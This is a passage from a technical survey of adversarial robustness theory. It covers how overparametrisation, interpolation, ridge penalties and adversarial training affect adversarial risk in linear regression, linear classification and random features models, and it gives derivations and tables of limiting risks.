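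Donhauser and colleagues likewise find that the best penalty grows with p/n. But the zero predictor scores 1 in every row, and the interpolator does worse than that from about p/n = 3.6 onwards. At p/n = 10, no penalty improves on predicting zero. At high ratios, much of the benefit of regularisation therefore comes from abandoning a fit that the data can't support.

The table also shows that stopping short of an exact fit doesn't make a larger model better here. Increasing p/n from 2 to 3 raises the best ridge model's adversarial risk by 0.155, about eight times as much as the penalty reduces it at p/n = 2. The standard risk also rises, because there are again fewer examples per input dimension.

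Label noise greatly widens the gap in adversarial risk between the interpolator and the best ridge model. Donhauser and colleagues' theorem also covers noisy labels, and one of their figures uses a noise variance of 0.2. With that noise, at p/n = 2 and ε = 0.4, the interpolator's adversarial risk is 1.13 and the best ridge model's is 0.86. The gap is 0.27, compared with 0.02 for noiseless labels. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without noise, but noise accounts for most of the gap in this example.

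### Classification under ℓ∞ attacks

In the regression example, ridge helps by shortening the fitted vector and doesn't improve its direction. At p/n = 2, the interpolator is at 45 degrees to β₀, and the ridge solution with λ = 0.2 is at 45.5 degrees. Multiplying the interpolator by 0.75 gives an adversarial risk of 0.728, which is lower than with any ridge penalty.

Shortening β doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, which depend only on the sign of x·β, so regularisation can lower the classifier's robust error only by changing the direction of β. For ℓ2 attacks, Donhauser and colleagues expected adversarial training to give nearly the same direction as standard training, and their simulations with ε = 0.5 show almost no benefit from ridge.

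Under ℓ∞ attacks they did find robust overfitting. The label in this experiment is the sign of the first input coordinate, so β₀ has a single nonzero entry. They trained the classifier against the attack with a ridge penalty of strength λ and the logistic loss, which keeps falling as an example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. With n = 1,000, p = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, the model can classify every attacked training example correctly. As λ goes to zero, it approaches the robust max-margin classifier, which puts the closest attacked training example as far as possible from the boundary.

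Reducing λ well below the value that gave perfect robust training accuracy substantially raised both the standard and the robust test error. Running unpenalised gradient descent for too many steps had the same effect. The labels contained no noise, but the training attack could introduce some. An attacker who shifts the first coordinate by 0.1 can push about 8 per cent of the training inputs across the true boundary, which in effect mislabels them. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with attacks that do not change the first coordinate, and the overfitting remained. They also used the CGMT to compute the exact limiting errors for an attack radius that shrinks like 1/√d, and the results agree with simulations.

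The proposed explanation is a conjecture about sparsity, meaning how few of the parameters are large. An ℓ∞ attack does more damage when the ℓ1 norm of β is large relative to its Euclidean norm, as it is when many entries have similar sizes. With a large λ, the fitted β has a small Euclidean norm and the loss is close to linear, so training favours a good average margin together with a small ℓ1 norm. With a small λ, the training example with the smallest margin matters most. In high dimension the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, so achieving a margin on all of them requires some weight in each of their directions, which makes β dense. In simulations, the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the Euclidean norm closely follows the robust error as λ varies.

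There is no proof that the penalty makes the solution sparser. The argument also relies on the true vector being sparse, which Donhauser and colleagues chose to match the tendency of ℓ∞ training towards sparse solutions. Their regression result needs no such choice because the ℓ2 problem is rotationally symmetric.

In another experiment with the same n, p and ε, Donhauser and colleagues flipped a growing share of the training labels and trained without a penalty. While the share was small, the classifier could still fit every attacked example. Once it was large enough to make a perfect fit impossible, the robust error fell below that of the max-margin classifier trained on clean labels. The wrong labels helped by preventing an exact fit, which for this classifier can do more harm than moderate label noise. An optimally tuned ridge penalty always gave an even lower robust error.

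### Benign overfitting and what ridge can repair

With noisy labels and inputs whose variance differs between directions, the harm from interpolation under attack can grow without limit, as in Hao and Zhang's result on benign overfitting. Let V be the total variance of the weak input directions that absorb the noise. These directions act like a ridge penalty of size V/n on the strong ones. Unless V/n goes to zero, this penalty distorts the fit in the strong directions, and the standard risk doesn't converge. But the squared length of the fitted vector is at least of order σ²n/V, where σ² is the noise variance. As V/n goes to zero, this length therefore goes to infinity and makes overfitting harmful under attack, unless σ² shrinks as fast as V/n.

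Hao and Zhang prove the same divergence for two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime when the input dimension grows faster than n.

They then ask whether an explicit ridge penalty can repair the damage. They prove that if the variances of the input directions and the corresponding weights of the true vector both decay slowly, no choice of λ gives both a bounded adversarial risk and a standard risk that falls as fast as the interpolator's. This is narrower than their stated conclusion that the two risks cannot both be small under suitable conditions, because the theorem does not rule out a bounded adversarial risk with a standard risk that falls more slowly.

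In Hao and Zhang's first example, the noise variance is n^(−1/4) and V is about √n, so the interpolator's squared length grows at least like n^(1/4). With a penalty λ = n^(−1/4), their upper bound on the standard risk still goes to zero. The noise part of the squared length is at most σ²/(4λ) = 1/4, and the signal part cannot exceed the squared length of the true vector. The adversarial risk therefore stays bounded, but the standard risk converges more slowly. Hao and Zhang note that this slowdown disappears if the variances or the weights decay quickly, because a model restricted to the leading directions then does well on both risks.

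### A bound for every interpolator

Donhauser and colleagues, and Hao and Zhang, analyse particular interpolators, which leaves open whether some other exact fit would be robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) answers this for inputs spread fairly evenly over the cube [0, 1]^d, with the dimension d fixed as n grows. The label is f(x) plus Gaussian noise ξ of variance σ², where f is an unknown function with s bounded derivatives (s need not be a whole number). An estimator interpolates with tolerance τ if its output at every training input is within τ of the label, so τ = 0 means an exact fit.

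Peng and Yang derive the minimax adversarial risk, which is the risk of the best possible interpolator on the hardest function f. Up to constant factors, it is

ε^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + D,

where D is the average over test inputs x of

E[max over training inputs within ε of x of (|ξᵢ| − τ)₊²],

and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The power of ε arises because the risk compares the prediction at the altered input with the true value at the original one, and f itself changes between the two points. The power of n is the usual cost of estimating a smooth function. Estimators that need not interpolate also pay these two costs. Only interpolators pay D.

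A short proof shows that D is unavoidable. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so every training label is pure noise. An interpolator's output at each training input must then be within τ of the noise ξᵢ there. If a test input has training inputs within distance ε, the attacker can move it to the one with the largest |ξᵢ|, where the squared error is at least (|ξᵢ| − τ)₊². The proof holds regardless of the interpolator's form or training algorithm.

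Without an attacker, an estimator in this setting can interpolate noisy labels and still achieve the optimal rate for standard risk. It can follow a good smooth fit almost everywhere and jump to the noisy label in a tiny neighbourhood of each training input. Ordinary test inputs almost never land on these spikes, but an attacker can increase the error by moving a test input to a single spike within reach.

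For exact fits, D depends on the number of training inputs within the attacker's reach, which is of order nε^d. If this number goes to zero, D is proportional to it, because the number is then roughly the probability that a spike is within reach. If the number stays above a constant, the risk doesn't converge. Once it is well above log n, D grows like log(nε^d), because the largest of many noise terms grows with their number. The interpolator then eventually does worse than predicting zero, which has bounded risk.

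More training data can therefore increase the adversarial risk, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In one of their simulations, inputs are uniform on [−2, 2], the noise has variance 0.5 and ε = 0.1. An attacker can reach about 5 per cent of the training inputs, which is 4 out of 80 or 15 out of 300. The largest of 4 squared noise terms averages 1.23, and the largest of 15 averages 2.22. The simulated adversarial loss of an interpolating local polynomial was 1.23 with 80 examples and 2.25 with 300, so the spikes account for nearly all of the loss. With the same additional data, the loss of a local polynomial that didn't interpolate fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

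Fitting the data loosely avoids the extra risk. If τ is at least a sufficiently large multiple of √(log n), D is negligible and the best interpolators match the best estimators of any kind. This tolerance is so large that the true function usually satisfies it, because the largest of n Gaussian noise terms is of order σ√(log n). If τ is only a constant multiple of σ, the extra risk is of the same order as for an exact fit. If τ grows, but more slowly than √(log n), the risk falls more slowly than any negative power of n unless the attack is extremely weak.

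### Where an exact fit is harmless

Peng and Yang conclude that overparametrised deep networks that interpolate cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. How much this matters depends on how densely the training inputs fill the space. In 100 dimensions, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 covers at most a fraction 0.2^100 of the cube, so with evenly spread inputs no realistic training set would put a spike within the attacker's reach. Peng and Yang also observe that higher dimension can make interpolation less harmful. For high-dimensional inputs such as images, the bound matters only if the data concentrate near a set of much lower dimension, which their assumption of evenly spread inputs excludes.

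Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied classification with two classes centred at μ and −μ, independent noise in every coordinate and a small share of flipped labels. They let d exceed n² by at least a logarithmic factor, far outside the proportional regime, so the training inputs are far apart. They proved that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit all the labels, including the flipped ones, and still have a robust error close to the share of flipped labels, the lowest possible. For ℓ2 attacks of bounded radius, this requires the length of μ to grow faster than d^(1/4).

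In their simulations with 50 training examples and 10 per cent flipped labels, the robust error fell steadily towards 10 per cent as d increased when μ had length d^0.3 or d^0.4. When μ had length d^0.2, the error fell at first and then rose. Inputs in this model are typically of order √d apart, so an ℓ2 attacker with a bounded radius cannot move a test input to a mislabelled training example. Fitting a wrong label also changes the classifier's direction only slightly, because the training inputs are nearly orthogonal to each other. Fitting noisy labels exactly therefore does not always ruin robustness, even in a large model.

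### Large models that stop short

Peng and Yang's bound depends on the sample size, the input dimension, the attack radius, the smoothness of the true function, the noise and the tolerance, but not on the number of parameters p. The bound applies even to a rule that predicts the label of the nearest training input, because this rule interpolates, although it has no weights to fit. In one simulation with 80 examples, this rule's adversarial loss rose from 0.53 without an attack to 0.96 at ε = 0.05, while that of the non-interpolating local polynomial rose from 0.07 to 0.16.

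A model with many parameters can fit its training data exactly, but training can stop before that point. Peng and Yang trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from weight and horsepower. The network was heavily overparametrised, with about 166,000 parameters and 300 training examples. Between epoch 30 and epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its median standard test error rose from 0.60 to 0.68, and its median adversarial error rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The attacks shifted each input by up to a tenth of its range. The adversarial error was lowest at epoch 20. The network's size did not change, so the increase came from the closer fit.

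Donhauser and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks with one hidden layer trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 3s. They first removed every image that their trial networks were slow to fit, to minimise noise. Networks that stopped early still had higher robust accuracy than those trained to convergence.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the most robust checkpoint of an image classifier trained against attacks with its last one. About 10 per cent of the test examples were robust at the earlier checkpoint but not at the last one, even though the model still classified them correctly without an attack. The paper attributes this loss to memorised noise that shrinks the margin around these examples.

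These experiments are evidence against training a large model until it fits its data exactly, but they provide little evidence about large models that stop short of an exact fit. For linear regression, training against an unrestricted ℓ2 attack is itself a way of stopping short. As Donhauser and colleagues point out, the worst-case training loss contains the term ε²‖β‖², so a model that fits every label exactly still has a positive loss. Allowing some training error in exchange for a smaller ‖β‖ can often lower that loss.

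## Linear regression trained against the attack

Javanmard and colleagues derived exact limiting errors for a linear model that trains against ℓ2 attacks, using isotropic Gaussian data with signal strength r² and noise variance σ², as in the earlier examples. (They let r² and σ² grow in proportion to p, which makes no difference once the risks are divided by p, because the fitted vector scales with the labels.) With the attacker's maximum in closed form, the training loss is the average over examples of (|e| + ε‖β‖)², where e = y − x·β is the training error. Expanding the square gives

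mean(e²) + 2ε‖β‖·mean|e| + ε²‖β‖².

The first and last terms are ridge regression with penalty λ = ε². The middle term penalises both the length of β and the absolute training errors, each more heavily when the other is large. An absolute value has a kink at zero, and a penalty with a kink tends to produce exact zeros. In the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm of β, the kink sets some parameters to zero. Here it sets some training errors to zero.

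### From the min-max problem to five numbers

Javanmard and colleagues put training into the form that the CGMT requires by treating the n training errors as free variables, constrained to equal the label noise minus X(β − β₀). An auxiliary vector u, with one entry per example, enforces the constraint, so X appears only in the product uᵀX(β − β₀).

Two terms replace this product. The first gives each training example an independent Gaussian error of variance R = σ² + ‖β − β₀‖², distributed like the model's error on a fresh example. The second describes how much training can shrink these errors by fitting β to the sample.

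What remains is to eliminate the long vectors. For a given length of u, the best direction of u is explicit, and so is the best direction of β − β₀. The length of β also appears in the loss, and a further auxiliary vector handles it, of which again only the length matters. The remaining Euclidean lengths still tie all the examples together. To separate them, the proof writes each length as a minimum of squares,

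‖v‖ = min over τ > 0 of ‖v‖²/(2τ) + τ/2.

Each training error then solves its own small problem, and the law of large numbers turns sums over examples into averages over a Gaussian variable. Five numbers are left:

- the length of β − β₀, which gives the standard risk
- the length of u, which is proportional to the root-mean-square training error under attack
- the strength with which the loss pulls β towards zero
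- two values of τ, one for the training examples and one for the parameters.

The limiting problem minimises over two of these numbers and maximises over the other three. It is convex in the first group and concave in the second, so simple gradient methods solve it.

The solution also describes the training errors. Let f be the error that the model would make on an example if it were fresh. After training on that example, the error has the same sign as f and the size

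(|f| − t√R)₊/(1 + k),

where k is the ratio of the examples' τ to the length of u, and t is a threshold that the solution determines. The model fits every example with |f| below t√R exactly and shrinks the other errors. The length of the fitted vector is t√R/(εk), so the same solution gives L and, with R, the adversarial risk.

### The best trade-off and the effect on standard risk

With unlimited data, the only trade-off is between standard risk and adversarial risk. Javanmard and colleagues minimise weighted sums of the two and find that the best vector is always β₀ multiplied by a factor of at most 1. For r² = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.5, the trade-off curve starts at β₀, which has a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. It ends at 0.52·β₀, which has a standard risk of 1.23 and an adversarial risk of 1.76.

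For finite n/p, they fixed the test radius at 0.5 and varied the training radius, which traces one curve for each ratio. As n/p grows, the curves approach the best possible curve and provably reach it in the limit.

Adversarial training can also raise or lower the standard risk, depending on how much data there is. When p exceeds n, small and moderate training radii lower it, because the fit is noisy and the attack acts as regularisation. When n exceeds p, a very small radius still lowers it, but by less as the amount of data grows. For r² = σ² = 1, their formula gives an initial fall of about 3.2 per unit of ε at n/p = 2 and only 0.2 at n/p = 10. At n/p = 10, the standard risk starts to rise at a radius of about 0.15, because there is little noise to suppress and the shrinkage mostly adds bias.

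Plotted against p/n, the standard risk keeps its double descent shape, and the peak moves to larger p/n as ε grows.

### Adversarial risk as the model grows

These size curves all show standard risk. The appendices to Javanmard and colleagues' paper contain proofs and the formula for small radii, but no curve or theorem for adversarial risk as a function of p/n. The trade-off curves show that, over the ratios plotted, the achievable pairs of standard and adversarial risk get worse with fewer examples per parameter. The paper is sometimes cited for the stronger claim that adversarial risk rises with model size.

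However, their equations determine the adversarial risk at every p/n. Solving them for r² = σ² = 1, with a radius of 0.5 in both training and testing, gives the values below. "Standard" means least squares, or the minimum-norm interpolator when p > n.

| p/n | Standard risk, standard training | Standard risk, adversarial training | Adversarial risk, standard training | Adversarial risk, adversarial training | Examples fitted exactly (adversarial training) |
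|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 2.28 | 1.84 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 2.31 | 8% |
| 1 | infinite | 1.88 | infinite | 3.32 | 27% |
| 1.7 | 2.84 | 2.47 | 5.25 | 4.43 | 74% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.42 | 4.20 | 87% |
| 5 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 99.98% |
| 10 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.58 | 2.58 | over 99.99% |

The adversarial risk also has a double descent, rising until p/n is about 1.7 and then falling to 2, the risk of the zero predictor. Small models have the lowest risk. From p/n = 5 onwards, adversarial training changes almost nothing, and the risk falls as it does for the minimum-norm interpolator, whose parameter vector shrinks towards zero.

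The middle term of the loss explains why the peak moves. The loss pulls β toward zero as strongly as a ridge penalty of ε² + ε·mean|e|/‖β‖ would. In this example the penalty is 0.66 at p/n = 0.5, 0.42 at 1 and 0.26 at 2, and it cannot fall below ε² = 0.25. Around p = n the training errors are still large enough to keep the penalty high, which removes the infinite peak of least squares. As the model grows further, the training errors vanish and the penalty loses much of its strength while the fit is still sensitive to noise.

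With unlimited data, the best training radius is the one expected in testing, because the training loss then converges to the adversarial risk. With less data, training at that radius regularises too little. At p/n = 0.5 and a test radius of 0.5, training at a radius of 1 instead of 0.5 lowers the adversarial risk from 2.31 to 1.97, just below the zero predictor's 2. For larger models, with p/n above about 1.3, no estimator can beat the zero predictor at this test radius unless the direction of β₀ is known beforehand, because n examples are too few to estimate that direction accurately enough. The high adversarial risk of large models in this example therefore reflects a shortage of data per input dimension at least as much as any weakness of adversarial training.

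A large enough training radius does produce the zero predictor. Ribeiro and colleagues show that β = 0 minimises the training loss exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, with the numerator in the norm of the attack. For ℓ2 attacks on isotropic Gaussian data, this ratio tends to

√(π/2)·√(p/n + r²/(r² + σ²)).

As p/n goes to zero, this threshold approaches the critical radius above which the zero predictor is the best linear model, which is 0.89 in the example. At p/n = 2, the threshold is 1.98. For any radius between 0.89 and 1.98, adversarial training at p/n = 2 returns a nonzero vector, although predicting zero would be better.

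### Why a small radius gives exact interpolation

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved that when p exceeds n and the training inputs are linearly independent, adversarial training with a sufficiently small positive radius gives exactly the minimum-norm interpolator. For ℓ∞ attacks, this is the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Adversarial training can therefore interpolate the data even though, as Donhauser and colleagues remark, an exact fit still has a positive worst-case loss.

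A single training example shows how this happens. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best β points along the input x or against it, and the worst-case error is |y − x·β| + ε‖β‖. Lengthening β by a small step reduces the first term by ‖x‖ times the step and increases the second by ε times the step. The worst-case error is therefore smallest at an exact fit when ε < ‖x‖ and at β = 0 when ε > ‖x‖, so the solution jumps from one to the other at ε = ‖x‖. In ridge regression, by contrast, the gain from reducing the squared error disappears as the error approaches zero, so any positive penalty prevents an exact fit.

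With n examples, the trade is between missing one label slightly and shortening β. Suppose that the interpolator misses label yᵢ by a small amount η, in the direction that shortens β. Let aᵢ be the rate at which the interpolator's norm changes with yᵢ. The miss adds 2ε‖β‖·η/n to the loss through the middle term, and the shorter vector saves 2ε²‖β‖·η|aᵢ| through the last. Both effects are proportional to η, so the miss pays only if ε|aᵢ| is greater than 1/n. The interpolator therefore remains optimal up to the radius

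1/(n·max|aᵢ|).

The 2022 paper gave only sufficient bounds on this threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues later proved that the formula is exact for any attack norm, with the dual norm of β in place of its Euclidean length.

For an ℓ2 attack on isotropic Gaussian data, aᵢ is close to fᵢ/((p − n)√L), where fᵢ is the error on example i of an interpolator fitted to the other examples. The threshold is then approximately

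(p/n − 1)·√(L/R)/mₙ,

where mₙ is the typical size of the largest of n standard Gaussian variables in absolute value. Since mₙ grows like √(2 log n), the threshold slowly goes to zero as n grows with p/n constant. With r² = σ² = 1 and p/n = 2, it is about 0.31 for n = 60, 0.23 for n = 1,000 and 0.16 for n = 1,000,000.

This resolves the apparent conflict with the proportional limit. At a constant radius ε > 0, a large enough training set will always contain a few examples so unusual that the model doesn't fit them, so it no longer interpolates the whole set. These examples can still be a tiny share of the set, as the table's last rows show. With training sets of practical size, a large model trained against a small attack may fit every example, just as it would without the attack. Donhauser and colleagues' point holds above the threshold, where training does shorten the vector at the expense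 of some training accuracy.

In simulations with n = 60 and p = 200, Ribeiro and colleagues found that as the penalty shrinks, training error falls gradually for ridge regression and the lasso but drops abruptly to zero for adversarial training. The same happened when they predicted a trait of wheat from up to 16,000 genetic markers, using 252 training examples. With 1,000 markers, ℓ∞ adversarial training at the best radius had a clearly lower test error than the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. With more markers, their test errors became similar. The test inputs were unaltered, so this experiment measured accuracy, not robustness.

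The threshold increases with p/n, and Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a reason to expect larger interpolators to be more robust. They support this with a bound on the gap between the square roots of the adversarial and standard risks, which depends on the ratio of the test radius to the threshold. For an interpolator, which has no training error, the bound simplifies to the test radius times the dual norm of β. The higher threshold therefore adds nothing to the earlier result that the minimum-norm vector gets shorter as p grows, and a short vector may simply be close to the zero predictor. When training and test attacks use different norms, the bound can grow like √p, which is consistent with the fragility of minimum-ℓ2-norm solutions to ℓ∞ attacks.

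### Ridge regression and the lasso

Below the threshold, adversarial training matches the limit of ridge or the lasso as the penalty goes to zero. When n exceeds p, it can also match them at positive penalties. Ribeiro and colleagues prove equivalences for inputs with a symmetric, mean-zero distribution, under conditions on the radius.

One simple case shows where the similarity comes from. If all labels are positive, the inputs have mean zero in the sample and no prediction exceeds its label, then mean|e| is just the average label ȳ. The training loss becomes

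mean(e²) + 2εȳ‖β‖* + ε²‖β‖*².

The penalty depends on β only through its dual norm. As ε varies, the solutions for ℓ2 attacks therefore also solve ridge regression with a suitable λ, and those for ℓ∞ attacks also solve the lasso. On data from 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables, the ℓ∞ solutions were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as the radius varied. The ℓ2 solutions resembled those of ridge, except that all coefficients dropped to zero at a radius of about 0.3, whereas ridge coefficients only decay towards zero.

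The adversarial radius and the lasso penalty λ also have to be chosen differently. If all labels are multiplied by ten, adversarial training with the same radius returns a vector ten times larger. The lasso needs a λ ten times larger to do the same, so its best penalty depends on the noise level. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues guarantee a bound on prediction error with a radius that does not depend on the noise variance. The square-root lasso, a variant designed for this purpose, has the same property.

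### Other attack norms and unequal variances

The exact calculation relies on the rotational symmetry of both the attack and the inputs. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) state in *Robust Linear Regression* that the CGMT approach doesn't yield explicit results beyond ℓ2 attacks on isotropic inputs. To handle any attack norm and Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix, they give up exact constants and replace the adversarial risk with its lower bound R + ε²‖β‖*². This bound is within a constant factor of the true risk and omits the product of error and norm. The vector that minimises it also minimises the adversarial risk, up to a constant factor.

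For ℓ2 attacks, this minimiser is a ridge-type shrinkage of β₀ with penalty ε². In the isotropic example with r² = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.5, it is 0.8·β₀ and has an adversarial risk of 1.85, about 5 per cent above the exact optimum of 1.76. For ℓ∞ attacks on isotropic inputs, the minimiser moves every coordinate of β₀ towards zero by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero, so a sparse estimator is appropriate for that attack.

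Dohmatob and Scetbon also calculate how much accuracy a robust model must give up. If a model is allowed to lose a certain share of the signal, it can be as robust as any linear model, up to a constant factor. In the example, that share is 4 per cent of the signal's variance. A stricter accuracy requirement may reduce robustness. All these results concern the best vector for a known data distribution. They don't cover estimation from n examples, so they don't show how overparametrisation affects the risk of a trained model.

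### Training by stochastic gradient descent

Sabelli analyses adversarial training step by step for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix. Stochastic gradient descent updates β using a new example at each step. In high dimension, the adversarial risk follows a curve that solves a system of differential equations. The analysis also covers logistic regression and inputs from two Gaussian classes.

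For squared loss with a single class, Sabelli proves that the adversarial risk evolves, up to constants that don't depend on d, like that of ordinary least squares with a changing learning rate and a changing ridge penalty. The gradient of the adversarial risk formula shows why. It points in the same direction as the gradient of R + λL with

λ = (ε² + √(2/π)·ε·√(R/L))/(1 + √(2/π)·ε·√(L/R)).

This penalty depends only on the radius and on the ratio of the vector's length to its root-mean-square error. It is large while β is short and falls as β grows and the error shrinks. If the ratio converges, so does the penalty, and training ends at a ridge solution. For the best vector in the example, 0.52·β₀, the penalty is 0.93, well above ε² = 0.25. Because the penalty changes during training, no constant learning rate guarantees that every step brings β closer to the optimum, even without label noise,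 whereas a suitable constant rate does guarantee this for ordinary least squares.

Time in these equations is the number of examples seen divided by d, so the curves show how adversarial risk changes as a model of a given size sees more data. Training uses each example only once, so the model cannot gradually memorise a fixed training set, and the results don't show what would happen if the model grew while the data stayed the same.

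## Random features regression, where model size varies on its own

Random features models let the number of parameters grow while the inputs, the true rule and the attacker's options stay the same. Hassani and Javanmard analysed such a model in a paper that appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2024. Their network has p hidden units and computes

f(x) = θ₁·s(w₁·x) + … + θₚ·s(wₚ·x).

Here s is a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, each wⱼ is a fixed random vector of length 1, and the output weights θ are the p fitted parameters.

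The data are the same as in linear regression, with isotropic Gaussian inputs, a true vector β₀ of length 1 and label noise of variance σ². An ℓ2 attacker moves the input x by up to ε. Training minimises the average worst-case squared error at the same radius ε, without a penalty term. The theorem gives the limiting adversarial risk as a function of p/d, n/d, σ² and ε.

Random features also provide a better baseline than linear models. Even without an attacker, linear models do best when small, but random features have their lowest risk at infinite size, partly because a limited number of random ReLU units can't reproduce a linear rule exactly. According to the theorem's formula, even with unlimited data the network misses about 45 per cent of the variance of x·β₀ when p = d, 14 per cent when p = 3d and 4 per cent when p = 10d. The missed part acts like label noise, so the risk peaks near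 p = n even when the labels contain no noise.

### From the network to a linear problem

For a linear model, the worst attack has an exact formula. A ReLU network is harder to analyse because an attack can switch hidden units on or off. Hassani and Javanmard prove that these switches hardly matter in high dimension. A perturbation δ shifts the input of unit j by wⱼ·δ, and the squares of these shifts add up to no more than a constant. With many units, almost all of the shifts are therefore tiny, and only units whose input was already near zero can switch. The network is nearly linear over the whole attack ball, and the largest error is

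|y − f(x)| + ε·(length of the gradient of f at x),

up to a remainder of order log(d)/d^(1/6). That remainder vanishes slowly. At d = 100 the expression still equals about 2, so at such sizes the evidence for the formula comes from simulations more than from the proof.

The gradient at x is the sum of θⱼwⱼ over the active units. Its length could differ from input to input, but Hassani and Javanmard show that it is nearly the same for all but a vanishing share of the training examples. The length has a simple limit. Each unit is active for half of all inputs, so the average gradient is b = ½(θ₁w₁ + … + θₚwₚ), which is the linear part of the network. Which units are active varies from input to input, and this adds a quarter of ‖θ‖² to the squared length:

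L = ‖b‖² + 0.25‖θ‖².

The next step is Gaussian equivalence, the substitution of Gaussian noise for the nonlinear part of each hidden unit. Hassani and Javanmard's proof needs output weights that are all small, because a few dominant units would not average out to something Gaussian. To guarantee this, they add a small penalty to the loss and let it go to zero after d has gone to infinity. With the substitution, the standard risk is

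R = σ² + ‖b − β₀‖² + 0.09‖θ‖².

Gaussian equivalence depends on the proportional regime. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that it can fail for random features under quadratic scaling.

The CGMT then reduces training to an optimisation over five numbers, as in linear regression. The derivation is longer because the hidden units are correlated and the attack term is no longer just the length of the parameter vector. R and L determine the adversarial risk by the same formula as for a linear model.

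Both R and L contain a multiple of ‖θ‖² that is absent for a linear model. A random features network therefore never has a lower adversarial risk than the linear predictor x·b. When the true rule is linear, the network's nonlinear part only increases this risk, but the network can't avoid having one.

### The published curves

The simulations that matched the theory at d = 100 and n = 300 used a noise variance of 0.5. Hassani and Javanmard minimised the worst-case training loss by gradient descent and averaged repeated trials (20 according to the text, 100 according to the figure's caption).

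When the radius ε is close to zero, the adversarial risk follows a double descent curve and is lowest at infinite model size. For n/d = 3 and noiseless labels, any radius up to 0.5 makes the risk lowest at a finite size above n, and the risk rises with every unit added beyond that size. With σ² = 0.5, the same happens for radii up to 0.05.

Stronger attacks change the shape of the curve. A network with very few units predicts almost zero, so each curve starts at the zero predictor's risk, 1 + σ². For ε ≥ 1 the risk rises to a peak beyond p = n and then falls, but never below its starting value. As ε grows, the peak moves to larger p/n, as it does for the standard risk in linear regression.

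The best p/n is lower when there is more data per input dimension. With ε = 0.1 and n/d of 100 or 1,000, the adversarial risk at one noise level rises over the whole plotted range of p/n. At another noise level, the best network has fewer parameters than examples whenever n/d is at least 10. With ε = 1, the risk shows the same rise and fall for every combination of noise and n/d, and it stays above the risk of the zero predictor.

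### Why very wide networks end up predicting zero

The formulas for R and L explain how all these curves behave when p is much larger than n and d. In this regime, the nonlinear parts of the hidden units act like p independent noise features, and a network can match all n labels with these alone, while its linear part b is zero. The required weights get smaller as p grows because the fit is spread over more units, and L is about 2.75(1 + σ²)·n/p. The training errors are zero, so the worst-case training loss is ε²L, which goes to zero as p grows.

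A network with a useful linear part cannot reach such a low loss, because ε²L is at least ε²‖b‖² at any size. So once p/n is large enough, adversarial training no longer learns a useful linear part. The trained network takes the right value at every training input, barely changes when an attacker moves that input, and is close to zero on almost all fresh inputs. This extreme form of robust overfitting happens at every positive radius, and the adversarial risk tends to 1 + σ² as p/n grows.

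The gradient length √L shrinks like √(n/p), the same rate as in Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound for functions that fit noisy data when inputs have length √d. In this model, extra parameters make a smooth fit possible, but that fit is useless for prediction.

Ordinary training behaves differently because it selects the smallest ‖θ‖ instead of the smallest gradient. In a wide network, the linear part adds very little to ‖θ‖², since many units can each contribute a small share of b. The ‖θ‖² needed to memorise labels also shrinks as p grows, but no faster than the ‖θ‖² needed for the linear part, so the balance between the two settles at a constant. At infinite width, the network predicts like ridge regression on the original inputs with penalty λ = 0.36·d/n. For the exact fit with the smallest gradient, the corresponding penalty is about 0.36·p/n, which grows with p.

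Ribeiro and colleagues proved for linear models that adversarial training with a small radius returns the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Here, by the same reasoning, the trained network approaches the exact fit with the smallest L as the training radius goes to zero. The table compares this fit with the minimum-norm fit from ordinary training, for n/d = 3 and σ² = 0.5. The adversarial risks are for a test radius of 0.1, and the zero predictor's risk is 1.5. The two fits coincide when p < n.

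| p/n | Smallest ‖θ‖: standard risk | Smallest ‖θ‖: adversarial risk | Smallest gradient: standard risk | Smallest gradient: adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.64 | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| infinite | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

After ordinary training, a larger network has a lower risk with or without the attack. For the smallest-gradient fit, the standard risk is lowest near p/n = 4 and then rises towards the zero predictor's risk. Without label noise, the smallest-gradient fit's lowest standard risk is about 0.33, near p/n = 2, compared with 0.03 for ordinary training of an infinitely wide network.

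Adversarial training in the limit of a vanishing radius therefore differs from ordinary training. In practice the difference may not appear at very small radii, because gradient descent started from zero first comes close to the minimum-norm fit. All exact fits have an adversarial training loss of order ε², so gradient descent then moves only slowly towards the one with the smallest gradient.

### How far the word "curse" applies

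For strong attacks, much of the damage that the title of Hassani and Javanmard's paper attributes to overparametrisation has another cause. Above the critical radius derived earlier for linear models, predicting zero beats every other linear predictor, and therefore every random features network. With β₀ of length 1, this radius is 1.25 for noiseless labels and 1.02 for σ² = 0.5, so no network of any size can beat the zero predictor at ε = 2. At ε = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the best possible linear predictor improves on the zero predictor by less than 0.1 per cent.

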